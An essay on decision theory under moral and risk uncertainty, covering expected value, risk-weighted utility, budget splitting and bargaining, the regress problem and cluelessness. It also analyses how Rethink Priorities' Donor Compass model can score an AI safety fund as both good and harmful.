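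Extreme caution can have the same effect in the other direction. Suppose Steady also had a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a million. Its EV would still be 0.999. But its score under a rule based only on the worst outcome would be minus one million, so a credence of about one in a million in that rule would be enough to make Steady worse than doing nothing. A rule based only on the best outcome might offset this in some cases, but the two need not cancel.

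MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, defend a more limited principle. If the stakes are much higher on one theory than another, and one's credences in the two aren't very different, it is appropriate to choose the option that performs best on the high-stakes theory. They apply this to evidential theories, which they argue have more at stake when an altruist's choice is correlated with those of many others. The condition on credences excludes the 99-to-1 case above. A simple average has no such condition, and anyone who adds one must specify how much the credences can differ.

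A method that ignores stakes has the opposite fault. It would treat the choice between a million lives and a stick of gum like any other disagreement, and MacAskill's examples were meant to show that we shouldn't. So a funder can't remove the problem by switching methods, but she can check whether her result depends on a very small credence. Moderate's win over Bold passes this check, since it rests on the half of her credence in the cautious theories.

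### Splitting the budget and bargaining

A funder can also divide her money among the projects. If she gives each theory's preferred project a share equal to her credence in that theory, 50% goes to Bold, 30% to Steady and 20% to Moderate. Suppose for simplicity that each project's score is proportional to its funding and that the scores add up. (Under REU this holds exactly if the projects do well and badly together. If they are independent, dividing the money also reduces risk.) The split then scores 3.36 under EV, -3.85 under REU and -1.85 under WLU.

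Splitting the budget seems fair when the worst a project can do is fail, but less so when theories disagree about whether it does good or harm. REU and WLU both rank wasting the whole budget above spending half of it on Bold. Every theory also ranks some other use of the money higher. Putting 30% into Bold and 70% into Moderate, for example, scores 3.46 under EV, -2.19 under REU and -0.62 under WLU.

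Nash bargaining looks for improvements of this kind. Imagine a delegate for each theory who accepts a plan only if it scores better than what would happen without a deal. Among the acceptable plans, the Nash solution is the one that maximises the product of the delegates' gains. To give more trusted theories more influence, we can raise each gain to the power of the credence:

(gain under EV)^0.5 × (gain under REU)^0.3 × (gain under WLU)^0.2

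If each delegate spends their own share when talks fail, the solution puts about 37% of the budget into Bold and 63% into Moderate. If no money is spent when talks fail, it puts everything into Moderate. The EV delegate does much better in the first case because she can threaten to fund Bold on her own.

Rethink Priorities thinks that the first assumption suits an individual less well than an organisation whose departments control their own budgets. It quotes Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who accept that there may be no fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree. They would pick whichever starting point makes the method work well overall. That is reasonable, but here the funder still has to decide whether Bold gets over a third of the money or none.

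The Nash solution itself avoids the problem of comparing scales, although Rethink Priorities also suggests that bargaining runs into it. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every plan's product by the same factor, so the same plan wins. This also makes the solution insensitive to how much a theory has at stake overall.

Rethink Priorities has compared several of these methods on a larger problem. It built a model parliament that roughly matches the moral views in a 2019 survey of effective altruists, and used it to allocate money among nine hypothetical projects. Following the favourite theory led to a strong preference for work on global catastrophic risks. Expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI, while a ranked-choice vote favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting, budget splitting and Nash bargaining all spread the money across cause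 areas. The delegates differed more in their moral views than in their attitudes to risk, but the inputs were the same each time, so the different allocations came from the methods.

### Which rule governs the choice of rule?

A funder who is unsure which decision theory is right will probably also be unsure how to combine the theories. She could adopt a further rule for choosing between expected choiceworthiness and Borda voting, but she might doubt that rule too. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should you look before you leap* calls this the guidance regress problem. If a principle can guide us only when it tells us what to do about our uncertainty, the regress seems to have no end.

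Tarsney argues in *Metanormative Regress* that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they believe in it. Suppose instead that a person can't rationally follow a rule she doubts unless a higher rule permits her to act despite the doubt. If she has doubts at every level, no choice is rational for her, even if she can reason without limit. But surely some choices are rational, so the supposition must be false.

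One reply is that the regress may end by itself, because at some level all the rules she finds plausible might agree. This happens in the running example if she considers only EV, REU and WLU as ways of combining the scores. Combining them by EV gives the averages above, so Moderate wins with 1.79. To combine them by REU, she treats the three theories as possible states of the world, with her credences as their probabilities. Under p², Moderate then scores 1.24, Steady 1 and Bold -4.23. WLU also favours Moderate, by 1.79 to 1. She can therefore choose Moderate without deciding which of the three should govern the choice. But the agreement disappears if she adds the favourite-theory rule, which picks Bold.

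*Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (Trammell 2021) offers a more general reply of this kind. As Tarsney explains it, the regress must converge if there are finitely many rules at each level, all of them score every option on a shared scale, and each rule compromises, meaning that its score for an option falls strictly between the lowest and highest scores from the level below. The favourite-theory rule doesn't compromise, because it copies one theory's score. Tarsney notes that even under these conditions, the regress may converge only after infinitely many levels unless one assumes more.

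MacAskill gives an example in which the regress never settles. Someone choosing between options A and B has a credence of 18/23 in a risk-neutral rule and 5/23 in a cautious rule that averages the square roots of the scores. The risk-neutral rule scores A at 1 and B at 0, while the cautious rule scores A at 0 and B at 4. At the next level up, the risk-neutral rule favours B, by 20/23 to 18/23, and the cautious rule favours A, by 18/23 to 10/23. The cautious rule's margin is again four times as large, so this is the original problem with A and B swapped, and they swap again at every further level. MacAskill concludes that in such cases there is no fact about which option is most rational.

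He also argues that the objection proves too much. If it is arbitrary to take account of doubts about decision theories but not doubts about how to combine them, it is just as arbitrary to take account of doubts about facts but not doubts about decision theories. The only non-arbitrary stopping point would be to ignore uncertainty altogether and tell people to do whatever is actually best, which would leave no role for decision theory.

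Andrew Sepielli distinguishes the conscious doubt that leaves someone feeling lost from the background doubt they have about almost everything. A guitarist who wouldn't bet her life on the names of the strings can still play a chord without hesitating. Sepielli accepts that this distinction explains how people manage to act, but not why it is reasonable to ignore the background doubt. He thinks it is at least better to take a leap of faith about a higher rule than about an ordinary one.

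Tarsney holds that people should maximise expected choiceworthiness whether or not they believe in that rule. This stops the regress, but it has an awkward consequence for the funder. In his version, the only normative doubts that matter are about how much objective reason there is to do something. Doubts about how to respond rationally to uncertainty don't matter, and EV, REU and WLU seem to be competing accounts of how to do that. If so, once she has settled what the outcomes are worth, she should ignore her 50% credence in the cautious theories and fund Bold. She could avoid this by treating an option's riskiness as an objective reason against it, but she would then need another way to decide which disputes about rationality count.

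### Can REU recommend itself?

The funder might need to hedge less if she had reason to lower her credence in one of the theories. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, proposes a test that could provide such a reason. In the test, you have to pick a decision theory now and use it for a decision you will soon face, without yet knowing what that decision will be. Pettigrew argues that no correct theory could forbid you from picking it, since it can't be irrational to use the theory that correctly identifies the rational options.

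Expected value passes if the states of the world don't depend on what you choose. It picks the option with the highest expected value in every decision, so no other theory can do better on average. To test REU, Pettigrew considers decisions with two options and two states, one of which has a probability of 0.3. Each of the four payoffs is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. He uses the risk function p² to score the prospect of choosing with p² or with some other power of p.

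The risk function p² favours powers between about 1.2 and 2 over itself, and p^1.5 favours powers between about 1.05 and 1.5 over itself. Each therefore supports being less cautious, though neither supports full risk neutrality. This is probably because a possible loss looks less important when one considers all the decisions one might face than when it is the worst outcome of a known decision. Background uncertainty had a similar effect when the funder counted risk in the world.

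Pettigrew tests versions of REU with powers from 0.5 to 2, in steps of 0.1, and finds that every one except 1, which is risk neutrality, fails to recommend itself. He doesn't prove that this holds for every other version of REU, but he finds the same fault in another family of risk functions and in most rules for people whose probabilities are imprecise. Whether a risk function recommends more or less caution depends on the decisions one expects to face. If the decision is whether to buy a bet, and some prices are more likely than others, p² can favour the more cautious p^2.1 over itself.

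Passing the test doesn't show that a theory is correct. A rule that permits everything passes, as Pettigrew notes, and so does the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. It is less clear how much failing counts against a theory. A defender of REU has already accepted that a plan can look best in advance and wrong when the time comes to carry it out, as with the Allais gambler who learns that her ticket is above 89. The defender may see the preference for a different risk function as another case of this, which she can handle by sticking to whichever policy she chose in advance. But then she can't also say that p² gives the right advice in each decision as it arises.

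Even a small change in the funder's risk function would matter. If she replaced p² with p^1.5 and kept her credences the same, REU would rank Moderate first, with a score of 1.35. Moderate's expected choiceworthiness would rise from 1.79 to 2.04, and Bold's from -1.0 to 0.3, so Bold would again count as better than doing nothing.

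## How can one grant model make an AI safety fund both good and harmful?

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a model that scores real charitable funds under several attitudes to risk and uses the scores to set a budget. One of the funds is Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which supports work on AI safety. Its score is large and positive for a risk-neutral donor. If the donor discounts the most optimistic outcomes and changes nothing else, the score becomes negative and about 25 times as large in magnitude.

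Rethink Priorities uses the model to run the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them according to the organisation's own assumptions. It also uses the model in Donor Compass, an online tool that lets donors enter their own assumptions and see the resulting split. Besides the AI fund, the model covers a biosecurity fund (Sentinel Bio), Longview's nuclear weapons fund, three animal welfare funds, the Lead Exposure Action Fund (LEAF) and the All Grants Fund of GiveWell, a global health charity evaluator.

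### How the model scores a fund

The researchers simulate each fund's effects thousands or millions of times. For funds that work on catastrophes, they mostly assume a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is unusually high now but will fall if humanity gets through this period. A fund that briefly lowers the risk therefore makes every later year of civilisation more likely, and the reverse is true of a fund that raises it.

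A donor's "worldview" reduces the simulations to one number. It contains a moral weight for each kind of effect, a discount factor for each of six periods, and a risk profile, which is a rule for collapsing a distribution of results into a single value. For each kind of effect:

score = moral weight × (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v₆d₆)

Each v is the value of the effect in one period under the chosen risk profile, and the d beside it is that period's discount factor. A fund's total score is the sum over its effects.

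Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a walkthrough based on data from 31 March 2026, applies this to a risk-neutral donor who gives no weight to animals. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, then 910, 325 and 65 in the next three periods. Multiplying these figures by discount factors of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 and adding the results gives about 12,900. Effects on health and income bring the total to 20,024.

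Sentinel Bio's score is 1.12 × 10³¹. Nearly all of this comes from people who might live more than 500 years from now, even though the donor multiplies value in that period by 0.1. She would have to lower that factor to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ before GiveWell's fund scored higher. A smaller factor also shrinks far-future gains and losses in the same proportion, so it can't change the sign of their sum.

### Discounting the most optimistic outcomes

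Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes a profile called Upside Skeptical for donors who don't trust the best results in the simulations. It ranks a fund's outcomes from worst to best and gives full weight to everything up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, the weight of an outcome at percentile k is

weight = e^(-(ln 100 / 1.5) × (k - 97.5))

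The weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile, and the profile gives no weight to outcomes above the 99.9th. The model then divides by the average weight, about 0.978, so that a guaranteed +1 still scores 1. Rethink Priorities chose a gradual decline to avoid an arbitrary jump from counting outcomes to ignoring them.

The walkthrough gives the scores of five funds under the neutral and sceptical profiles. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows how much credence a donor must have in the neutral profile for a fund's expected choiceworthiness to be positive, if she puts the rest in the sceptical profile.

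| Fund | Neutral | Upside Skeptical | Break-even credence in neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | -5.18 × 10²⁹ | 4.4% |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | -5.21 × 10²⁹ | 4.5% |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | -2.71 × 10³¹ | 96.1% |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | always positive |
| LEAF | 18,689 | 16,994 | always positive |

GiveWell's score falls by only 1% because its best simulated results are not much better than its typical ones. The three catastrophe funds change sign because the profile discounts rare gains but not rare losses. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of +1,000, a 0.5% chance of -1,000 and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 10 - 5 = 5. But the gain falls in the top percentile, where the profile gives outcomes at most 1% weight, so its contribution shrinks from 10 to about 0.03. The loss still contributes about -5, and the project's score is -5.1. The gain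 would have to be about 164 times as large as the loss for the score to be positive.

In this example, the most likely outcome is no effect at all, with a probability of 98.5%. Scores can therefore be negative even when the most likely outcome is harmless, although the walkthrough explains them by suggesting that it is slightly harmful.

Whether the project counts as good or bad can depend on where the discounting starts. If a donor simply ignored the best 0.5% of outcomes in the example, half the gain would remain and exactly cancel the loss. The project would be good if she ignored less than that and bad if she ignored more. Rethink Priorities calls its own threshold a judgment call and acknowledges that a different one would have produced different results.

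In the discussion of the launch, Michael St Jules mentions a view that discounts extreme benefits and extreme harms symmetrically. If we also apply the formula to the worst 2.5% of outcomes, the example scores about +0.03, which makes it almost worthless but not harmful. So a donor who merely thinks that simulations exaggerate extreme results has no reason to accept the negative score. She needs a further reason to distrust the good extremes more than the bad ones, such as a belief that the researchers or the funds are too optimistic.

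### Distrust of long shots is not fear of harm

The user guide describes several other profiles. Downside Critical multiplies every harm by 5. Combined does this and discounts the best outcomes too. There are also versions of weighted-linear utility. The three invented projects show how different the first few are:

| Profile | Steady | Moderate | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 2.8 | 5 |
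| Upside Skeptical | 1 | 2.64 | 2.89 |
| Downside Critical | 1 | 2 | -15 |
| Combined | 1 | 1.82 | -17.6 |

Bold has a one-in-ten chance of doing serious harm, yet it is still the best project under Upside Skeptical, the profile that gives the AI fund a negative value. Bold's chance of success is 10%, far above the 2.5% below which the profile discounts benefits. Upside Skeptical is therefore the wrong choice for a donor who is afraid of doing harm. It penalises projects whose benefits are unlikely, and it makes a project look harmful only if the project also has some chance of harm.

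Upside Skeptical is a version of Buchak's REU. Its risk function sets any chance below 1 in 1,000 to zero and turns a 1% chance into about 0.003%. Above 2.5% the function is a straight line, and it turns a 10% chance into 8%. By comparison, r(p) = p² turns a 10% chance into 1%.

All the profiles in the user guide apply to the distribution of a fund's own effects, so they express caution about the difference the fund makes rather than about how the world turns out. The 2023 study also scored projects by how much they raised the REU of the whole world, but the user guide lists no profile of that kind. If the future is either good or lost, a donor who applied the Upside Skeptical risk function to the whole world could never count a fund as harmful for making the good future more likely. On the neutral figures, the AI fund does make it more likely, provided that its chance of helping doesn't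 depend on how large the future would be. The fund's negative score therefore depends on applying the risk function to the fund's own effects, as well as on distrusting optimistic simulations.

### How likely is the AI fund to do harm?

The walkthrough, the user guide and the methodology page don't state the model's chance that the AI fund does harm. Duffy comes closest in Rethink Priorities' launch discussion, where she says that some catastrophe funds have a high enough chance of raising existential risk that a very risk-averse donor might avoid them. She doesn't give a figure or name the funds.

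Multiplying the AI fund's published sceptical score by the average weight of 0.978 gives -2.65 × 10³¹, the expected value that remains after discounting. The published neutral score is 1.10 × 10³⁰, so the discounting must have removed benefits worth 2.76 × 10³¹. The neutral score is the small difference between those benefits and the remaining loss. If the removed benefits were 4% smaller, even a risk-neutral donor would count the fund as harmful.

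The fund's expected harm is therefore at least 96% as large as its expected benefit. If successes and failures are equally large, the fund makes things better in at most 51% of the cases where it has any effect. A scenario in Duffy's earlier companion study put that figure at 55%. For Sentinel Bio, the same calculation shows only that expected harm is at least 4% as large as expected benefit.

So the break-even credence of 96% results mostly from how evenly the model balances good and harm for the AI fund. None of the three documents explains why AI safety grants should be so much closer to this balance than biosecurity grants. Without the underlying probabilities, we also can't tell whether the fund has a substantial chance of slightly raising the risk of extinction or a tiny chance of raising it a lot. A donor might know which is more plausible even if she couldn't judge the final score.

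A margin this thin also requires many simulations. Suppose 5% of the runs show an effect, all effects are equally large, and 51% of them are good. The average across all runs is then a thousandth of one effect. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is more than twice the average, so the estimated sign could easily be wrong by chance. With a million runs, the standard error is less than a quarter of the average. Simulations with a few enormous outcomes would need even more runs.

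### An average and a split

The walkthrough then considers a donor with $10 million who has 80% credence in the sceptical profile and 20% in the neutral one. Weighted by those credences, the average values are about +1.8 × 10³⁰ for Sentinel Bio, -2.1 × 10³¹ for the AI fund and 19,800 for GiveWell. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she gives everything to Sentinel Bio, even though it counts as harmful under the sceptical profile, which she trusts more.

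According to the walkthrough, her 80% credence makes no practical difference, because the neutral scores are so much larger than sceptical scores of around 10⁴. But only GiveWell and LEAF have sceptical scores of that size. Sentinel Bio's sceptical score is astronomically large, like its neutral score, and would outweigh it at 96% credence in the sceptical profile. She would then move the whole $10 million to GiveWell. The two catastrophe funds with the highest neutral scores could lose a donor who is nearly certain of the sceptical profile, while the AI fund could lose one who has even a 4% doubt about the neutral profile.

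The choice of common scale for the two profiles has little effect on these thresholds. Dividing each profile's scores by their standard deviation across the five funds lowers the break-even credence to about 92% for the AI fund and 2% for Sentinel Bio.

Splitting the money by credence instead gives GiveWell $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. By the sceptical scores, the $2 million does about 6.5 × 10²⁴ times as much harm as the $8 million does good. The sceptical profile therefore ranks the split below wasting all the money, which is also the drawback of putting half the budget into Bold.

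The AI fund gets nothing under either method. Even a donor fully confident in risk neutrality would give it none of a $10 million budget, because its risk-neutral score, though positive, is only a tenth of Sentinel Bio's.

### What happens with larger budgets?

Each fund in the model has a curve showing how much less each extra dollar achieves as the fund grows. The model allocates the budget in instalments, each to the fund where the next dollar does the most good. With $100 million, the risk-neutral donor in the walkthrough gives $60 million to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to the nuclear fund, mostly alternating between them. She would start giving to the AI fund only after diminishing returns had cut the value of another dollar to the other two funds by about 90%.

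If the donor instead splits $100 million with 70% credence in the neutral profile and 30% in the sceptical one, Sentinel Bio gets $40 million and the nuclear fund and GiveWell get $30 million each. The two worldviews have the same moral weights and discount factors and differ only in how they treat the best outcomes, although the walkthrough attributes the split to moral uncertainty. In another case, the donor gives 40% credence to worldviews that value animals, and animal welfare funds get 40% of the money. The AI fund gets nothing in any of the walkthrough's seven scenarios.

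In the walkthrough, scepticism about the far future changes where a donor gives but doesn't make her diversify. The risk-neutral donor gives her first $10 million to biosecurity, and the sceptical donor gives hers to GiveWell. Donations are spread across causes because of diminishing returns and because the budget is divided between worldviews. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that pure expected value might suggest giving everything to AI, while a little risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours a more diversified portfolio, but the walkthrough doesn't support this.

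The curves also can't show a good fund becoming harmful as donations grow. They multiply a fund's effectiveness by a number that starts at 1 and falls, which can only make a good fund less good. But if a fund makes its safest grants first, later ones could be more likely to backfire. A higher chance of harm can wipe out a fund's expected value, as it does for Bold when that chance rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If a fund starts out harmful, the multiplier oddly makes each extra dollar do less damage than the one before. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish between a falling chance of success and a rising chance of harm, and that people with different attitudes to risk would weigh the two differently.

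### What has changed since the launch

By November 2026, the methodology page described a model that separates disbelief in the simulations from dislike of risk, which the walkthrough's risk profiles had mixed. A worldview now has a "skeptical profile", which adjusts the most extreme simulated results, and a risk profile, which can penalise a chance of harm or of no impact. This is an improvement because scepticism is a view about the facts, whereas a risk profile is a decision theory. If researchers showed that the extreme simulations were realistic, a donor should drop her scepticism but might reasonably stay risk-averse.

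Rethink Priorities has also replaced the single discount factor for each period with two. One covers "wash-out", the possibility that effects fade or that the future is smaller than assumed. The other covers cluelessness, here meaning that the best guess about whether the effects are good or bad is arbitrary. A factor of zero removes the period from the calculation. At launch, five of the fund's 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Duffy said then that the discount factors poorly distinguished cluelessness from the view that only people who already exist matter. The new version gives a separate moral weight to years lived by people born later.

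The model now uses six aggregation methods, down from nine, and still averages their recommendations, weighted by the organisation's credence in each. The page gives no new scores for the funds. The March figures still help explain how the signs flip, but they may not describe the current model.

### Where the money goes, and what critics say

According to one commenter, the allocation at launch gave 46% to animal welfare. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000 across the funds in the model, following the recommended split. Rethink Priorities says the share for animals is large because there are so many of them, each is cheap to help, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophes.

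Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* notes that the split among AI, biosecurity and nuclear funds is less certain than the rest, because it depends on each area's share of total extinction risk. Small changes in those shares can move large parts of the budget. The model also doesn't fully capture how one grant affects another. In AI policy, one bad campaign can damage other groups' chances when they may be lobbying the same government. Rethink Priorities thinks this concern may be greatest for AI grantmakers. It is still preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis.

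The commenter who cited the 46% figure doubted that so much should go to animals when AI might soon transform the world. Marcus Davis replied that the model already cut the value of all non-AI funds by 40%. He chose that figure by informally asking several people, including some at AI companies, and using his own judgment. He added that raising the cut to 90% would not send much more money to AI. This is partly because, in the March scores, a 90% cut leaves Sentinel Bio at 1.12 × 10³⁰ and the nuclear fund at 1.11 × 10³⁰, both still just ahead of the AI fund under the neutral profile. Under the sceptical profile, the model rates the AI fund as harmful however much the other funds are cut. The newer model replaces the blanket cut with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective.

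Another commenter on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* found the Donor Compass question about risk hard to interpret. At one end of its scale, donors choose whatever has the best average outcome, even if it may do harm. At the other, they avoid both doing harm and betting on very unlikely outcomes. The commenter couldn't tell what the points in between meant, and pointed out that avoiding any possibility of harm would rule out every donation. The question also asks about two attitudes at once. Someone who dislikes betting on unlikely outcomes but accepts some risk of harm would fund Bold, while someone with the opposite attitudes would not, and neither can express their view with a single answer.

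Nick Laing criticised the makeup of the team, arguing that half the researchers had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. This matters because the project involves perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis disputed this description, noting that the project's leader had begun her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher. He didn't claim that the organisation was unbiased, but said it published its assumptions for this reason and asked critics to identify specific inputs they thought were wrong.

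Publishing estimates has helped correct at least one error. After Vasco Grilo asked about Rethink Priorities' published range for the number of hens that cage-free campaigns help per dollar, Duffy found a typing error and corrected the range from 3.6–22 to 3.6–29. Whether the AI fund's estimated value is positive or negative depends on a much less visible input, the fund's chance of doing harm. Critics can't dispute that number in the same way unless Rethink Priorities states it as plainly.

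## When is there no justified view about the sign?

The AI fund's sign depended on one input, its chance of doing harm, and attitudes to risk mattered only once somebody had estimated that chance. For some projects, perhaps nobody can justify an estimate. Vasco Grilo's doubt about whether the hen campaigns help or harm soil animals was an example. Philosophers call this cluelessness, which means having no justified view on which of two options has the better total consequences. Switching decision theories doesn't resolve it, because EV, REU and WLU all need probabilities.

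### Effects that nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman raised the worry in a 2000 paper, and Greaves's *Cluelessness* is partly a reply to him. In her example, someone walking home stops to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them get to places at slightly different times than they otherwise would have, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of helping the old lady.

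Such effects don't fade with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. We also can't count on the good effects to cancel the bad ones, because the sum of many independent effects tends to drift away from zero. If an act has a million side effects, each equally likely to be +1 or -1, their total will typically be about 800 above or below zero, which is far larger than a foreseeable benefit of +1. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

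We can still compare the expected values of helping and walking past. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. If we give the two stories the same probability, they cancel out, and only the foreseeable +1 is left. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness and thinks they pose no problem.

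Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the principle that two possibilities should get equal probabilities if we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Without restrictions, the principle gives contradictory probabilities. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, we can divide the possibilities into red and not red, which gives red a probability of one half, or into ten colours, which gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. We are surely right to give heads and tails equal probabilities when we know nothing else about a coin, and statisticians make similar assumptions when they interpret medical trials. She admits that nobody knows exactly how to restrict the principle, but thinks it clearly applies when each story has an exact counterpart.

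Her solution doesn't carry over to every decision theory. Suppose Steady's certain +1 came with unforeseeable side effects worth either +1,000 or -1,000, with equal probability. Its EV would still be 1, but a funder who applies p² to the difference she makes would score it at -999 + 0.25 × 2,000 = -499, and she would have to judge helping the old lady similarly. If she applied p² to the value of the whole world instead, Steady would still be worth +1, because the world is just as unpredictable when she does nothing.

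### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves thinks a second kind of case, complex cluelessness, is a real problem. In these cases, we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity with the steadiest scores in Duffy's comparison. Evaluators mostly count the deaths of young children that bednets prevent. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may later have children, and lower child mortality also changes how many children other parents have. Greaves thinks these effects may well be larger in total than the benefit to the child, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. She also mentions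 Emily Clough's worry that when foreigners fund health services, governments feel less pressure to provide them.

In these cases, the arguments that an intervention does good have no exact counterparts among the arguments that it does harm. For example, the evidence that the world has too many people doesn't mirror the evidence that it has too few. No plausible principle requires us to be 50% confident in a claim just because the arguments on each side are inconclusive.

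To see what is at stake, let the nets be worth +1 to the children they save. Let their effect on population be worth +10 if growth is good and -10 if it is bad, and let q be the probability that growth is good:

EV = 1 + 10q - 10(1 - q) = 20q - 9

The nets do good in expectation if q is above 0.45. If someone settles on 0.5, the expected value is +1, the same as without the population effects. If they instead find every value from 0.3 to 0.7 equally defensible, the expected values range from -3 to +5.

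### A set of probabilities instead of one

Greaves considers describing the second person as having imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. On this view, if the evidence doesn't favour one assignment over another, a rational person stays neutral between them. But she allows that a sceptic may be right to say that each of us should settle on a precise probability, in which case complex cluelessness would be uncomfortable but raise no special problem.

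Earlier, someone who found it equally credible that Bold's chance of harm was 0.05 or 0.25 averaged the two chances and got an EV of 2.5. But a person with imprecise credences has no justified weights for an average, so she keeps the whole range.

| Chance of harm | Doing nothing | Bold | Bold with a sure +1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | -2.5 | -1.5 |

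She needs a new test to compare options. The usual one is the maximality rule, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher EV under every probability assignment in the set. By this rule, neither Bold nor doing nothing is better than the other. Moderate is better than doing nothing, since its EV stays positive however often it backfires. So imprecision leaves the sign undetermined only if the range of EVs includes zero.

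The last column shows that Bold and doing nothing are incomparable rather than tied. If they were tied, adding a sure +1 to Bold would make it the better option. But the improved Bold still has a negative EV at the top of the range, so the two remain incomparable. The improvement would have to exceed 2.5 to make Bold better than doing nothing. Yet the improved Bold is clearly better than the original, because it scores higher in every row, even though their ranges overlap. A funder can therefore know that she has improved a project without knowing whether it is better than doing nothing.

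Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) applies the maximality rule to the priorities of effective altruists. He argues that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and very hard to assess, and that anyone who takes this seriously and accepts the rule will struggle to defend the usual rankings of causes.

### The argument from unawareness

Greaves is concerned with considerations that we know about but can't weigh. Anthony DiGiovanni has written a sequence of essays about unawareness, his term for our situation when we can't describe considerations in enough detail or haven't thought of them at all. In Bold's table, for instance, the cell marked +100 stands for countless detailed futures, some worth far more than 100 and some perhaps worse than nothing. Other futures don't fit under any heading the funder has thought of. DiGiovanni's *Resource guide* warns that people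 use "clueless" in importantly different ways, and his own conclusion is stronger than Greaves's. His *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (2026) derives that conclusion from three premises.

The normative premise concerns what would justify a preference on impartial grounds, that is, by comparing the consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times. DiGiovanni imagines an idealised version of the funder who could work out all these consequences and add them up. To be justified in preferring Bold to doing nothing, the real funder has to expect, in some broad sense, that her idealised self would give Bold the higher EV. She doesn't have to be certain of this or calculate anything herself, but she needs more than the impression that Bold is a good idea.

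The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of two options' consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting the idealised EV of one to be higher than, lower than or equal to that of the other. On this premise, we should neither assign precise EVs to such options nor force ourselves to guess, without numbers, which is better.

The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions. DiGiovanni thinks the largest effects of what we do now may depend on superintelligence, the settlement of space and possibly other universes, none of which we understand well. The possibilities we discover are also a biased sample, because we tend to notice the ones that interest us. And when we sort possible futures into manageable categories, each category still contains both very good and very bad futures.

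DiGiovanni distinguishes doubt about how good an outcome is from doubt about whether a project makes it more likely, and the two compound each other. In an example with invented numbers, a project aims to stop AI with goals unlike ours from taking control. A future run by such an AI is worth 0.4, because it may still contain something of value, and a future run by humans is worth anything from 0.1 to 1, depending on how cruel or wise they are. If the project shifts one percentage point of probability from AI control to human control, its EV lies between -0.003 and +0.006. If the shift could be anything from half a point toward AI control to two points toward human control, the range widens to between -0.006 and +0.012.

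DiGiovanni concludes that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. This applies to bednets, AI safety, and doing nothing. It would apply even to Steady if it were a real project, because nobody could guarantee that its total effect was +1.

Ignoring DiGiovanni's argument can lead us to choose badly if anything besides impartial consequences matters. He points out that the argument doesn't undermine other reasons, such as honesty and compassion. If it is sound, a campaigner who might tell a lie to protect the far future loses her reason to lie but still has a reason to be honest. Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, suggests that we lose nothing by treating the argument as mistaken, since if it is sound, no choice is better supported than another. This would be right if impartial consequences were all that mattered.

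### Why not use a best guess?

Critics of the conceptual premise say that a funder should act on her best estimate, however rough, because she has to do something. Some add that no two options are ever incomparable, because we always have to choose. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to choose one particular option. If someone has to pick one of two unmarked doors, her choice isn't evidence that the door she picked is better.

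A more practical version of the objection is that people who commit to precise probabilities make better decisions. DiGiovanni replies that if "better" means doing more good on average over some collection of decisions, the critic has already chosen how to weight those decisions and assumed that the present one resembles them. This reply is convincing for total consequences, since nobody has ever observed the total consequences of any decision. It is weaker for short-term questions, where we can compare forecasts with what happened.

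The summary also reports a different objection from Greaves and MacAskill, who suggest that unawareness is only more uncertainty, and that we already know how to trade off uncertain prospects. DiGiovanni thinks unawareness differs from betting on a horse race, where the bettor can list the horses, because someone trying to improve the far future can't list the outcomes she is supposed to be trading off. She could add a row called "everything else" to her table of outcomes, but she would have no reason to give that row one value rather than another.

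Greaves's solution to simple cluelessness was to treat unknown benefits and unknown harms as cancelling, and MacAskill has endorsed this for effects on who is born. DiGiovanni thinks a funder can't set the net effect of undiscovered considerations to zero in this way, because each discovery tells us something about what remains undiscovered. If she learns of an unexpected way for her project to backfire, she should probably suspect that there are more, but it is unclear how much more pessimistic she should become. Symmetry would be easier to defend if funders had made no such discoveries, but they have already found many such considerations on both sides.

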